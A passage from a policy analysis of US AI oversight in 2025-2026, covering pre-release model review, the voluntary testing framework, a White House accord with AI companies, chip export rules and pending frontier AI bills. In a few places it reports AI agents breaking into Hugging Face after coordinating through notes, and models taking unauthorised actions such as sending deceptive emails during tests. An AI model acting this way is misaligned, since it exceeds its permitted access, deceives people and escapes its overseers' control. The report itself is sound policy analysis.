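1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified set of benchmarks, or standard tests, for how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. They also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
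2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
4. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen their defences, especially in critical infrastructure.

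Developers do not have to take part. Under Section 3(c), Section 3 does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for AI models. That limit applies only to powers under Section 3, so it did not stop the administration from acting against Fable 5 by other means.

Biden's Order 14110 required companies to tell officials about planned large training runs, possibly months before there was anything to test. Trump's order gives officials the model itself, which is much better evidence of what it can do, but only if the company agrees and only when the model is nearly ready for release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible. The July break-in shows the weakness of that timing. OpenAI researchers traced it back to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased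 model began leaving notes for one another. A review just before release would not have covered that work. Order 14110 would have required OpenAI to report on the model's training if it passed the threshold.

The range of risks covered is also narrower. Biden's order covered weapons and loss of human control as well as cyberattacks. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security. The government now relies mainly on CAISI's agreements for biological and chemical risks.

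### The framework nobody can read

The administration finished the voluntary framework by 3 August, a day or two after its deadline, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The next day it presented the framework at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The administration did not release the framework to the public.

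Nolan learned some of the contents from people familiar with the briefing. A covered model is closed (the developer keeps the weights to itself), performs at the state of the art and poses a national security risk, but the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. A mixed group of officials, rather than a single agency, runs the review. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the developer's own employees may use it only in limited ways. If that last detail is right, the framework does more than the order to address companies' internal use of powerful models before anyone outside has examined them, a risk that earlier proposals often missed.

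Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that the framework excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download, though officials told companies they were considering adding them. The exemption covers many of the Chinese models that worry Washington most. CAISI can still test these models after their release, because it needs nobody's permission to test a model it can download. For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and NIST (2026) published CAISI's assessment on 17 July. But the government does lose the chance to examine such models before their release.

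### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and attempts by models to get into systems they should not.
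2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord mentions that turning its measures into law might eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. The accord covers alignment and biological risks that Order 14409 leaves out, but its reports go to company boards, so it adds nothing to what the government knows.

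Trump also signed an order that day replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). CAISI's website now uses a third name for the centre (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*), but its description of the centre's job has barely changed since 2025. In December the centre was accepting comments, due by February 2027, on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people do harmful tasks.

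| | Reporting duty (Order 14110) | Institute's testing agreements | Review under Order 14409 | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | October 2023 to January 2025 | Since August 2024 | Since June 2026 | Since September 2026 |
| Legal basis | Executive order using the Defense Production Act | Agreements with each company | Executive order citing no specific statute | None |
| Owner | Commerce Department | NIST's institute, now CAISI | NSA director decides coverage; Treasury, the NSA and CISA share the design | The companies' boards |
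| Trigger | 10^26 training operations | A major new model from a company that has signed | Classified score for cyber ability; reportedly closed models only | Training or deploying a frontier model |
| Duty | Compulsory reports on training, security and test results | Voluntary access before and after release | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | Promise to run four layers of checks |
| Publicity | Threshold public, reports confidential | Some results published | Benchmarks classified, framework unpublished | Text public, findings go to boards |

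### Secrecy and the NSA's two jobs

CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished a month after the White House meeting. By then a coalition of groups from the left and right was demanding its release. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that keeping the framework secret favours the large companies that have read it over open-source developers, whom the administration largely left out of the preview. Some smaller companies fear that customers will prefer models with the government's apparent approval.

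The framework was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Foreign sharing matters because the British institute also tests American models and publishes some of its findings. In August it disclosed that two of these models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests, such as sending deceptive emails.

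Classifying a test of hacking ability makes sense because a developer that had seen the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them. That reason does not apply to the voluntary procedure, which is more about dates, access and confidentiality. Secrecy also means that outsiders may not notice if the next president lets the reviews lapse, much as they could not see that the vulnerabilities process was idle before 2013.

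In June, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about the pause on 30 June (Office of Senator Budd (2026)). The GLM-5.2 assessment appeared less than three weeks later, so the pause either ended quickly or did not apply to Chinese models.

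Another criticism is that the NSA's director helps set the threshold and then decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no qualified outsider is in a position to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already hold security clearances and take no money from AI developers, check the NSA's standards, and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. The government would still make the final decision. This would address much of the objection without declassifying the tests, though it would add time to a review that lasts only 30 days. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI oversight, would rather give the job to a civilian agency that the public can question.

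### The case for voluntary review

The administration opens Order 14409 by arguing that the United States leads in AI because it refuses to stifle companies with burdensome regulation. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists the removal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" among Trump's achievements. On this view, companies will cooperate because they also want secure systems, and a licensing office would delay the models that defenders need.

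Participation has been good so far. In June the White House publicly pressed Meta to submit its models, as OpenAI and Google were already doing (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). Meta attended the August meeting and signed the accord. But it did so under pressure from a government that had just forced Anthropic to suspend a model, so its participation is weak evidence of what companies would do if officials lost interest.

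Critics disagree about whether the arrangement is too weak or too strong. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, told reporters that the government must be able to block dangerous releases, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and thought it could prove more arbitrary than Biden's. Both criticisms can be right, because Order 14409 itself gives officials no power to stop a release, but the Fable 5 case shows that they can use other powers to do so without a published standard.

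The Congressional Research Service says the review could fail if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is not long enough to find the dangers. The order also provides no new money.

### Ended, amended or replaced?

Trump abolished a compulsory duty to report and has not brought it back. Voluntary testing before release continued at CAISI throughout, and his June 2026 order extends it. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) therefore oversimplifies when it describes the order as a full circle completed in 17 months.

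The reporting duty therefore *ended* in January 2025. The institute and its agreements were *amended*. The name, priorities and terms changed, but the testing continued and reached more companies. The wider function of keeping the government informed about the most capable models is best described as *replaced in part*. Officials probably know more now than in 2024 about what the strongest closed models can do to a computer network, but they have lost the right to know about training runs in progress, the security of the weights, and companies that choose not to take part.

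### What the predictors would have said

On inauguration day, no statute required either policy. The Defense Production Act gives the president broad power to collect information but does not mention AI. Congress had not passed the bills that would have written the institute into law.

The institute had its own director and staff, and Congress had allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on it in fiscal 2024. The reporting duty had a trial survey and a proposed rule at BIS, but no budget line. Technology companies had also supported the institute, while the trade association NetChoice had attacked Order 14110 as red tape, though most of the frontier developers it covered had not.

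It is harder to judge whether the two parties saw a shared threat. Several Republican senators had warned that AI could help people make weapons, but the 2024 Republican platform did not mention that danger. It called Biden's executive order on AI dangerous and promised to repeal it.

| Policy | Transition | Outcome | Statute | Owning agency | Shared threat | Industry opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
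| Reporting duty (Order 14110) | 2025 | Ended, 2025 | No | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| AI Safety Institute and its agreements | 2025 | Amended, 2025 and 2026 | No | Yes | Unclear | No |

Ownership and industry cost both pointed to the right outcome for the two policies, while statute and shared threat did not distinguish between them. The forecast would still have been weak, because even policies with neither a full owner nor a full statute usually survived. The tables would therefore have rated the reporting duty as risky but more likely than not to last. The forecast for the institute depends on its threat score, which is unclear. A yes would put it in a group that almost always survived, and a no would put it with a handful of NASA programmes that mostly failed.

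The platform was a much better guide than any of the four because it included a promise to repeal Biden's order. That promise did not mention the institute, and renaming the institute was an easy way to cut its connection to the order.

Nor could anyone have predicted from January 2025 scores that pre-release review would return, because it returned in response to a model that did not yet exist. By the summer of 2026, the score for shared threat would clearly have been yes, because Trump's own order and Democrats such as Trahan both treated the most capable models as a matter of national security.

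## Which other AI rules outlived the president who made them?

Biden kept the AI policies he inherited from Trump in 2021. In 2025 Trump inherited a much longer list, covering chip exports, the government's own use of AI, data centres and orders of synthetic DNA as well as model testing. He rewrote most of those policies, but several of the new versions do much the same thing as the old ones.

### Trump's first AI orders under Biden

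In February 2019 Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which directed agencies to favour AI in their research budgets, open more government data and computing power to researchers, and help set technical standards. Executive Order 13960 of December 2020 set nine principles for civilian agencies' own use of AI, including accuracy and accountability, and required each agency to publish a yearly list of its AI uses.

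Congress wrote much of the 2019 order's research programme into the National AI Initiative Act, part of the same January 2021 defence act that created the National Cyber Director. The Act set up a small White House coordinating office, which opened eight days before Biden became president. It also gave NIST two years to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

Biden revoked neither order, but agencies were slow to carry them out. Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho, researchers at Stanford, looked for public evidence that agencies had met 45 requirements in the two orders and a related 2020 statute. They could confirm fewer than 40%, and nearly half of the agencies they checked had published no list of AI uses. The delays began under Trump, whose budget office was fifteen months late with guidance that the 2019 order required. In December 2022 Congress passed a law requiring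 agencies to produce the lists for five years.

### The chip controls of 2022

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of them. In October 2022 BIS began to require licences for sending the most powerful AI chips, and equipment for making advanced chips, to China. It normally refused to grant these licences. Nvidia responded with chips that connected to one another more slowly, which kept them just within the limits.

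BIS closed that gap in 2023 by using a measure called total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The main limit is 4,800, and Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800. From November 2023 the controls also applied to companies headquartered in China, even if they received the chips in another country.

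As with the encryption rules, no statute orders any of this.

### How the diffusion rule worked

The 2022 and 2023 controls still left Chinese companies able to smuggle chips through other countries or rent computing power there. The AI Diffusion Rule, which Biden's administration issued a week before he left office, tried to deal with this by controlling where in the world large AI data centres could grow. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes its aim as limiting what adversaries could get and keeping most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. Kharon, a research firm that tracks sanctions and trade risks, describes it as a three-tier system:

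1. Eighteen allies, including Britain and Japan, could go on buying advanced chips almost freely.
2. Countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, would normally get none.
3. Every other country had a cap of 790 million units of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100 chips. Small orders, of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, did not count towards it.
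4. Data-centre operators could apply to build beyond the caps if they met security standards. American operators with the broadest approval had to keep at least half of their AI computing power at home and could put no more than 7% in any one country from the middle group.
5. Companies also needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Open-weight models were exempt.

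Compliance with most of the rule was due in May 2025, but some security obligations for data centres would not have started until January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

### Why it fell and the 2022 controls stood

Commerce stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 but kept enforcing the older controls on China and Russia. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* confirmed at the time that the older controls remained. Both policies had the same agency, legal basis and adversary, so none of those can explain the difference.

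One difference was how much each rule could still cost Nvidia. The company had already lost most of its legal sales of top chips to China under the 2022 controls, and had adjusted. The diffusion rule would have rationed sales to well over a hundred more countries, including Poland, India and Israel. Nvidia opposed it as soon as the Biden administration announced it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Governments in this middle group also objected, and Commerce complained that the rule had damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status".

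Timing also mattered, though less. When the presidency changed, BIS had been running the China controls for more than two years, and no one yet had to comply with the diffusion rule. But the much narrower outbound investment rule was just as new and survived, so the diffusion rule's breadth probably hurt it more than its newness did.

Commerce said the rule was "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler one. A draft replacement reached the White House regulatory office in February 2026, and Commerce withdrew it in March, according to *US Commerce Department Withdraws AI Chip Export Rule*, Tech Jacks Solutions' summary of a Reuters report.

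Shelving the diffusion rule also created doubt about controls that Trump wanted to keep. The rule had moved the 2023 requirement on companies with Chinese headquarters into a different section of the regulations. When Commerce stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether that requirement still applied, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, reported that Commerce confirmed it did on 31 May 2026, more than a year later.

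GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) concluded that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress. Congress could therefore strike it down, but only with Trump's signature or by overriding his veto. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that the government has five years to pursue export violations, so companies that relied on the announcement took some risk.

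### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, a new rule formally removed most of the diffusion rule but restored part of its approach. It dropped the control on model weights and the special licence exceptions, but kept the worldwide reach of US controls over foreign-made chips. It also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, through which chips might leak to China. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt if the exporter files reports.

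Its main addition covers rented computing. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million units of total processing performance (about 760 H100s) to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster.

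*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. It was BIS's most important AI rule of the year, and BIS still issues the licences. But the agency's announcement unusually describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026).

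### Permission to sell to China

Trump loosened the 2022 controls as well. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, replaced a presumption of denial for certain chip sales to China with case-by-case review. The chips it covers include Nvidia's H200, which has the same total processing performance as the H100. BIS limits a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the number it has shipped to US customers. The seller must also show that the sales will not take factory capacity from American buyers, and the Chinese customer must screen out unauthorised remote users.

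Ten months later, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quoted the committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, as saying that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That was true of the newest chips but hard to reconcile with the January rule. Leaders of both parties name China as the threat but still disagree about which chips to sell it.

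The permission to export chips to China has not yet been through a change of president. A later president could revoke it but could not recall chips already in Chinese data centres, just as exported encryption software could not be recalled. Each loosening of the chip controls is therefore harder to reverse than each tightening.

### How agencies use AI

In 2024, Biden's budget office issued two memoranda, M-24-10 on how federal agencies use AI and M-24-18 on how they buy it. Trump's budget office replaced them with M-25-21 and M-25-22 on 3 April 2025.

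| Duty | 2024 memoranda | 2025 memoranda |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer in each agency | Required | Kept |
| Senior board to oversee AI in large agencies | Required | Kept |
| Public list of AI uses | Yearly | Kept, as the 2022 statute requires |
| Which uses need safeguards | Two categories, affecting people's rights or their safety | One category, "high-impact" |
| Testing, impact assessment and monitoring | Required by 1 December 2024 | Kept, with a new deadline of 3 April 2026 |
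| Staff training and human oversight | Required | Kept |
| Discrimination | Separate duties to look for it and reduce it | Dropped as separate duties; impact assessments still cover civil rights |
| People affected by a decision | Notice, appeal and, where practicable, a human alternative to the AI | Appeal kept |
| Uses that fail the safeguards | Stop, unless the agency grants a waiver | Kept |
| Purchasing | Avoid dependence on one seller; protect government data | Kept, with a new preference for American AI |

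Most of the administrative structure survived, and the duties that disappeared mainly concerned fairness and individual choice. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires the budget office to issue guidance on federal AI and update it every two years. The guidance must include best practices for reducing discriminatory bias, but the act sets no minimum standard. Trump therefore had to replace any guidance he withdrew before long, but he could decide what the replacement contained.

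### The NIST framework

NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, close to the deadline in the 2021 Act. It sorts the work of handling AI risks into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), much as the Cybersecurity Framework does for computer security.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, which would change part of the framework's content but not its method. The framework also has support outside Washington. For example, a Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gives companies a defence in court if they substantially follow NIST's supplement on generative AI. Deleting the framework would now cause trouble for companies and states that have built it into their own rules.

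### The national security memorandum

In October 2024 Biden signed NSM-25, which pushed the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. An accompanying framework required extra scrutiny for some uses and banned others, including removing human control from steps critical to a president's decision on nuclear weapons. Trump left the memorandum in force for sixteen months, then replaced it on 5 June 2026 with NSPM-11, which also ordered the update to the autonomous weapons directive.

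The White House fact sheet says NSM-25 burdened agencies with "ideological mandates". The new memorandum, NSPM-11, continues the push for adoption and bars companies from disabling or changing, without prior approval, an AI system that the armed forces depend on. The privacy group EPIC objects that it has no equivalent of the old list of banned and high-impact uses. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) interprets NSPM-11 and the June order on model testing as a turn towards caution. Klare and EPIC can both be right, because Klare compares Trump with his own first year and EPIC compares him with Biden. On the evidence so far, Trump replaced the adoption policy and ended the framework of limits.

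### Data centres

Biden signed Executive Order 14141 six days before leaving office. It opened federal land to very large AI data centres, provided that developers covered their own costs, supplied new clean power and met security standards. When asked about it the day after his inauguration, Trump said it sounded like something he would like. The Energy Department kept looking for sites and proposed sixteen that April.

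On 23 July 2025 Trump revoked the order and signed another, Executive Order 14318, which also offers federal land and speeds up permits. Its list of favoured power sources includes gas, coal and nuclear. A day later the Energy Department named four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. The programme had continued throughout, so the new order counts as a replacement, although it dropped the clean power condition.

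### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and someone could try to order parts of a dangerous virus from them. Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for suppliers to screen orders, partly because AI might help people design such sequences. Under the resulting 2024 framework, federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that attested to screening. The framework outlived the executive order, but in May 2025, days after buyers were due to start complying, Trump gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework.

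The new policy, NSTM-6, appeared on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* finds it stronger than the old one in several ways:

- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software that NIST has verified, in place of attesting for themselves.
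- Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised.
- Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution.

The policy still does not cover privately funded buyers, and NIST's duties depend on its budget. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, fifteen months before the next inauguration.

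Nucleic acid synthesis screening is the only case here in which the replacement rule requires more of companies than the original. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, credits rare bipartisan agreement on the security case and industry support for putting screening into law. Suppliers that already screen lose business to those that do not, so a rule for everyone helps them. Congress is considering bills in both chambers that would cover the whole market.

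### Does the older pattern hold for AI?

The scores below describe each policy on inauguration day. NSM-25 takes two rows because its two halves met different fates.

| Policy | Transition | Outcome | Statute | Owning agency | Shared threat | Industry opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research order (13859) | 2021 | Kept | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Federal AI use order (13960) | 2021 | Kept, with weak compliance | Partly | No | No | No |
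| National AI Initiative Act | 2021 | Kept | Yes | Partly: office just opened | Yes | No |
| Chip controls on China | 2025 | Amended, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear: companies fought extensions |
| Diffusion rule | 2025 | Idled, 2025; mostly ended, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Budget office memoranda | 2025 | Replaced, 2025 | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| NIST AI framework | 2025 | Kept; revision ordered, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
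| NSM-25: adoption of AI | 2025 | Replaced, 2026 | No | No: spread across agencies | Yes | No |
| NSM-25: banned and high-impact uses | 2025 | Ended, 2026 | No | No | No | No |
| Data-centre order (14141) | 2025 | Replaced, 2025 | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| DNA synthesis screening | 2025 | Replaced, 2026 | No | No | Yes | No |

All three AI policies in the 2021 transition survived, as did all 15 cases from older fields. Seven of the ten AI policies in the 2025 transition survived, counting the reporting duty and the AI Safety Institute. That 70% is close to the 76% for older fields in 2025, so AI policies were not obviously more fragile than others facing the same president.

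| Predictor | Favourable score: AI cases surviving, 2025 | Other scores: AI cases surviving, 2025 | The 74 older cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis in statute | 2 of 2 | 5 of 8 | 88% against 84% |
| Owning agency | 3 of 4 | 4 of 6 | 91% against 71% |
| Shared threat | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 88% against 57% |
| No industry opposition | 6 of 7 | 1 of 3 | 87% against 71% |

Ten cases are too few for firm conclusions, and recoding one would change any line of the table. Still, industry opposition best separates the AI policies that survived from those that did not, whereas in the older fields all three policies that trade groups openly opposed survived. The diffusion rule suggests that timing may explain the difference. Unlike key recovery, it came out too late for companies to negotiate a weaker version before the change of president. Its full burden on companies remained when Trump took office, and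 his officials stopped enforcing it within four months.

Agency ownership was the best predictor of survival in the older fields, but it helped AI policies less. In the older cases, policies with an owning agency and a shared threat almost always survived, even without a statute. BIS had staff and legal powers for both chip policies, but AI has since become important enough that the White House decides its policy directly, which leaves an agency less room to continue its work unnoticed.

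Trump also set some policies aside before their replacements were ready, which his predecessors had not done with the critical infrastructure directives. His officials stopped enforcing the diffusion rule 18 months before they issued a substitute, and the replacement for the DNA framework was pending over the same period.

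## What would help AI safety provisions last past January 2029?

The Constitution bars Trump from being elected a third time, so a new president will take office on 20 January 2029. No federal statute yet requires developers to test frontier models or report on them. The main ways to change that or make up for it are a bill to write CAISI into law, a broader bill called the FRONTIER Act, clauses in the annual defence act, and state laws, chiefly in California and New York.

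Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 dies, and its sponsors must introduce it again. Democrats will then control both houses, but a bill will normally need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. In September 2026, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* described Trump as still opposed to regulation.

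### The bill to codify CAISI

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously advanced a bill that would write CAISI into law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress had provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. The bill would also rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

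The committee's leaders thought $20 million was too little but did not agree on another figure. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, proposed $100 million and then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many technical experts it could hire. The chairman, Brian Babin, wanted more money too but worried that a higher figure might slow the bill. Appropriators would still decide the centre's funding each year, whatever figure the bill contained.

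House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The CAISI bill will probably have to start again in January.

Writing the centre into law would do more to protect its existence than its testing. A wider draft that Obernolte published in June with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan would have the commerce secretary appoint the director, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), so a new secretary could change the centre's direction by replacing its head. The centre's guidelines and standards would be voluntary, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, so companies could still decline to take part.

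### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with two more Republicans and two more Democrats (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would make several of today's voluntary practices compulsory. Its duties would increase with company size (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026), and companies in higher tiers would also have to meet all the requirements of the lower tiers.

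| Tier | Which companies | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on the risks of each new model; tell the government about critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly independent audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
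| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over three years | Give a licensed outside verifier continuing access to records and risk assessments |

A new under secretary of commerce would write the rules and license the verifiers. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model. A provisional suspension would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. Where the reason was catastrophic risk, that would rule out improvised action like the administration's against Fable 5. But it would also leave the emergency power with one political appointee, who might not want to use it.

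The bill's best protection against a president unwilling to enforce it is its enforcement clause. Companies that broke the transparency or verification rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, and both the US attorney general and any state attorney general who opted in could sue for it. Congress let only the US attorney general enforce the TikTok law, so one letter from Attorney General Pam Bondi could reassure Apple and Google.

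The FRONTIER Act would already require companies to report loss of control over a model. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor, asked to add language on containment, meaning measures that keep a model inside its test environment. He also wanted a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

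The vote didn't happen. On 16 September Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said it might have to wait until 2027 because "a bill of that magnitude needs work". The Politico report, reposted in *No AI regulation until next year* (Mark, 2026), also says that OpenAI supports key parts of the bill.

In November the sponsors released a revised outline under which a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary would lead the new office and developers with more than $5 billion in annual revenue would need outside evaluations. Three other House members published a rival outline, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that several committees claim authority over AI and compete to lead. The Democrat Frank Pallone is expected to replace Guthrie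 as chair in January, which would remove one obstacle but not the rivalry between committees.

### State laws and federal preemption

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety information and report incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. No president can revoke either law, but Congress can override both (preemption).

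In 2025, Republicans tried to impose a multi-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to one. Obernolte has since said that the moratorium was never a "long-term solution" (Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026)). In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

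The FRONTIER Act is narrower. Its sponsors cut back the preemption after seven weeks of comments, according to a Trahan statement on Capitol Releases. The bill would now stop states from placing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, which are transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. Trahan's office says the clause targets the California and New York laws and Illinois's SB 315, but it also says the ban covers "new" obligations, so it is unclear how much of the existing laws would remain.

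Federal preemption of state AI laws might make oversight less durable. If a president stopped federal testing today, the California and New York laws would still apply. If Congress overrode those laws and the next president then stopped the federal office's work, companies would face neither the state laws nor federal testing. State attorneys general could still sue under the federal law, but a hostile administration could use rulemaking to weaken the details of the duties they enforce. Congress could reduce this risk by letting the state laws take effect again whenever the federal office stopped licensing verifiers or publishing audits.

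Supporters of preemption say companies need one national standard instead of a patchwork of state laws. A commentary in Fortune (2026) counters that the states that have acted are becoming national standard-setters in practice. Trump may also refuse to sign a bill without preemption. The White House's proposal would mostly overrule state AI regulation, according to an article posted by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. The same article asked whether Democrats should wait for the midterms to give them more leverage. Democrats now have more leverage, but they still need some Republican votes to pass a law.

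### The defence act

Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, which makes it the easiest way to get a narrow AI clause into law. The House Armed Services Committee released the final text for fiscal 2027 on 8 December (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*), and both chambers still had to vote on it. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has nine divisions, including ones on water projects and forests, but none devoted to AI.

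The Senate committee's version would have put the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons into statute. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes both chambers' bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. Checking that power is a good reason for Congress to act, but a clause of this kind can require little. The 2024 clause on nuclear weapons covers only what AI "should" not do. Democrats will write the fiscal 2028 defense authorization act, probably by the end of 2027, and parts of the FRONTIER Act may have a better chance of passing in it than in a separate bill. Trump could veto it, but Congress overrode his veto of the act that created the National Cyber Director.

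### Scoring the options

The table scores each bill as if Congress had passed it unchanged and the transition came now. The last three rows cover the voluntary arrangements already in place.

| Provision | Status in December 2026 | Statute | Owning agency | Shared threat | Industry opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI bill | Passed committee | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee; outline revised | Yes | Yes, if Congress funds the new office | Yes | Unclear: OpenAI backs key parts |
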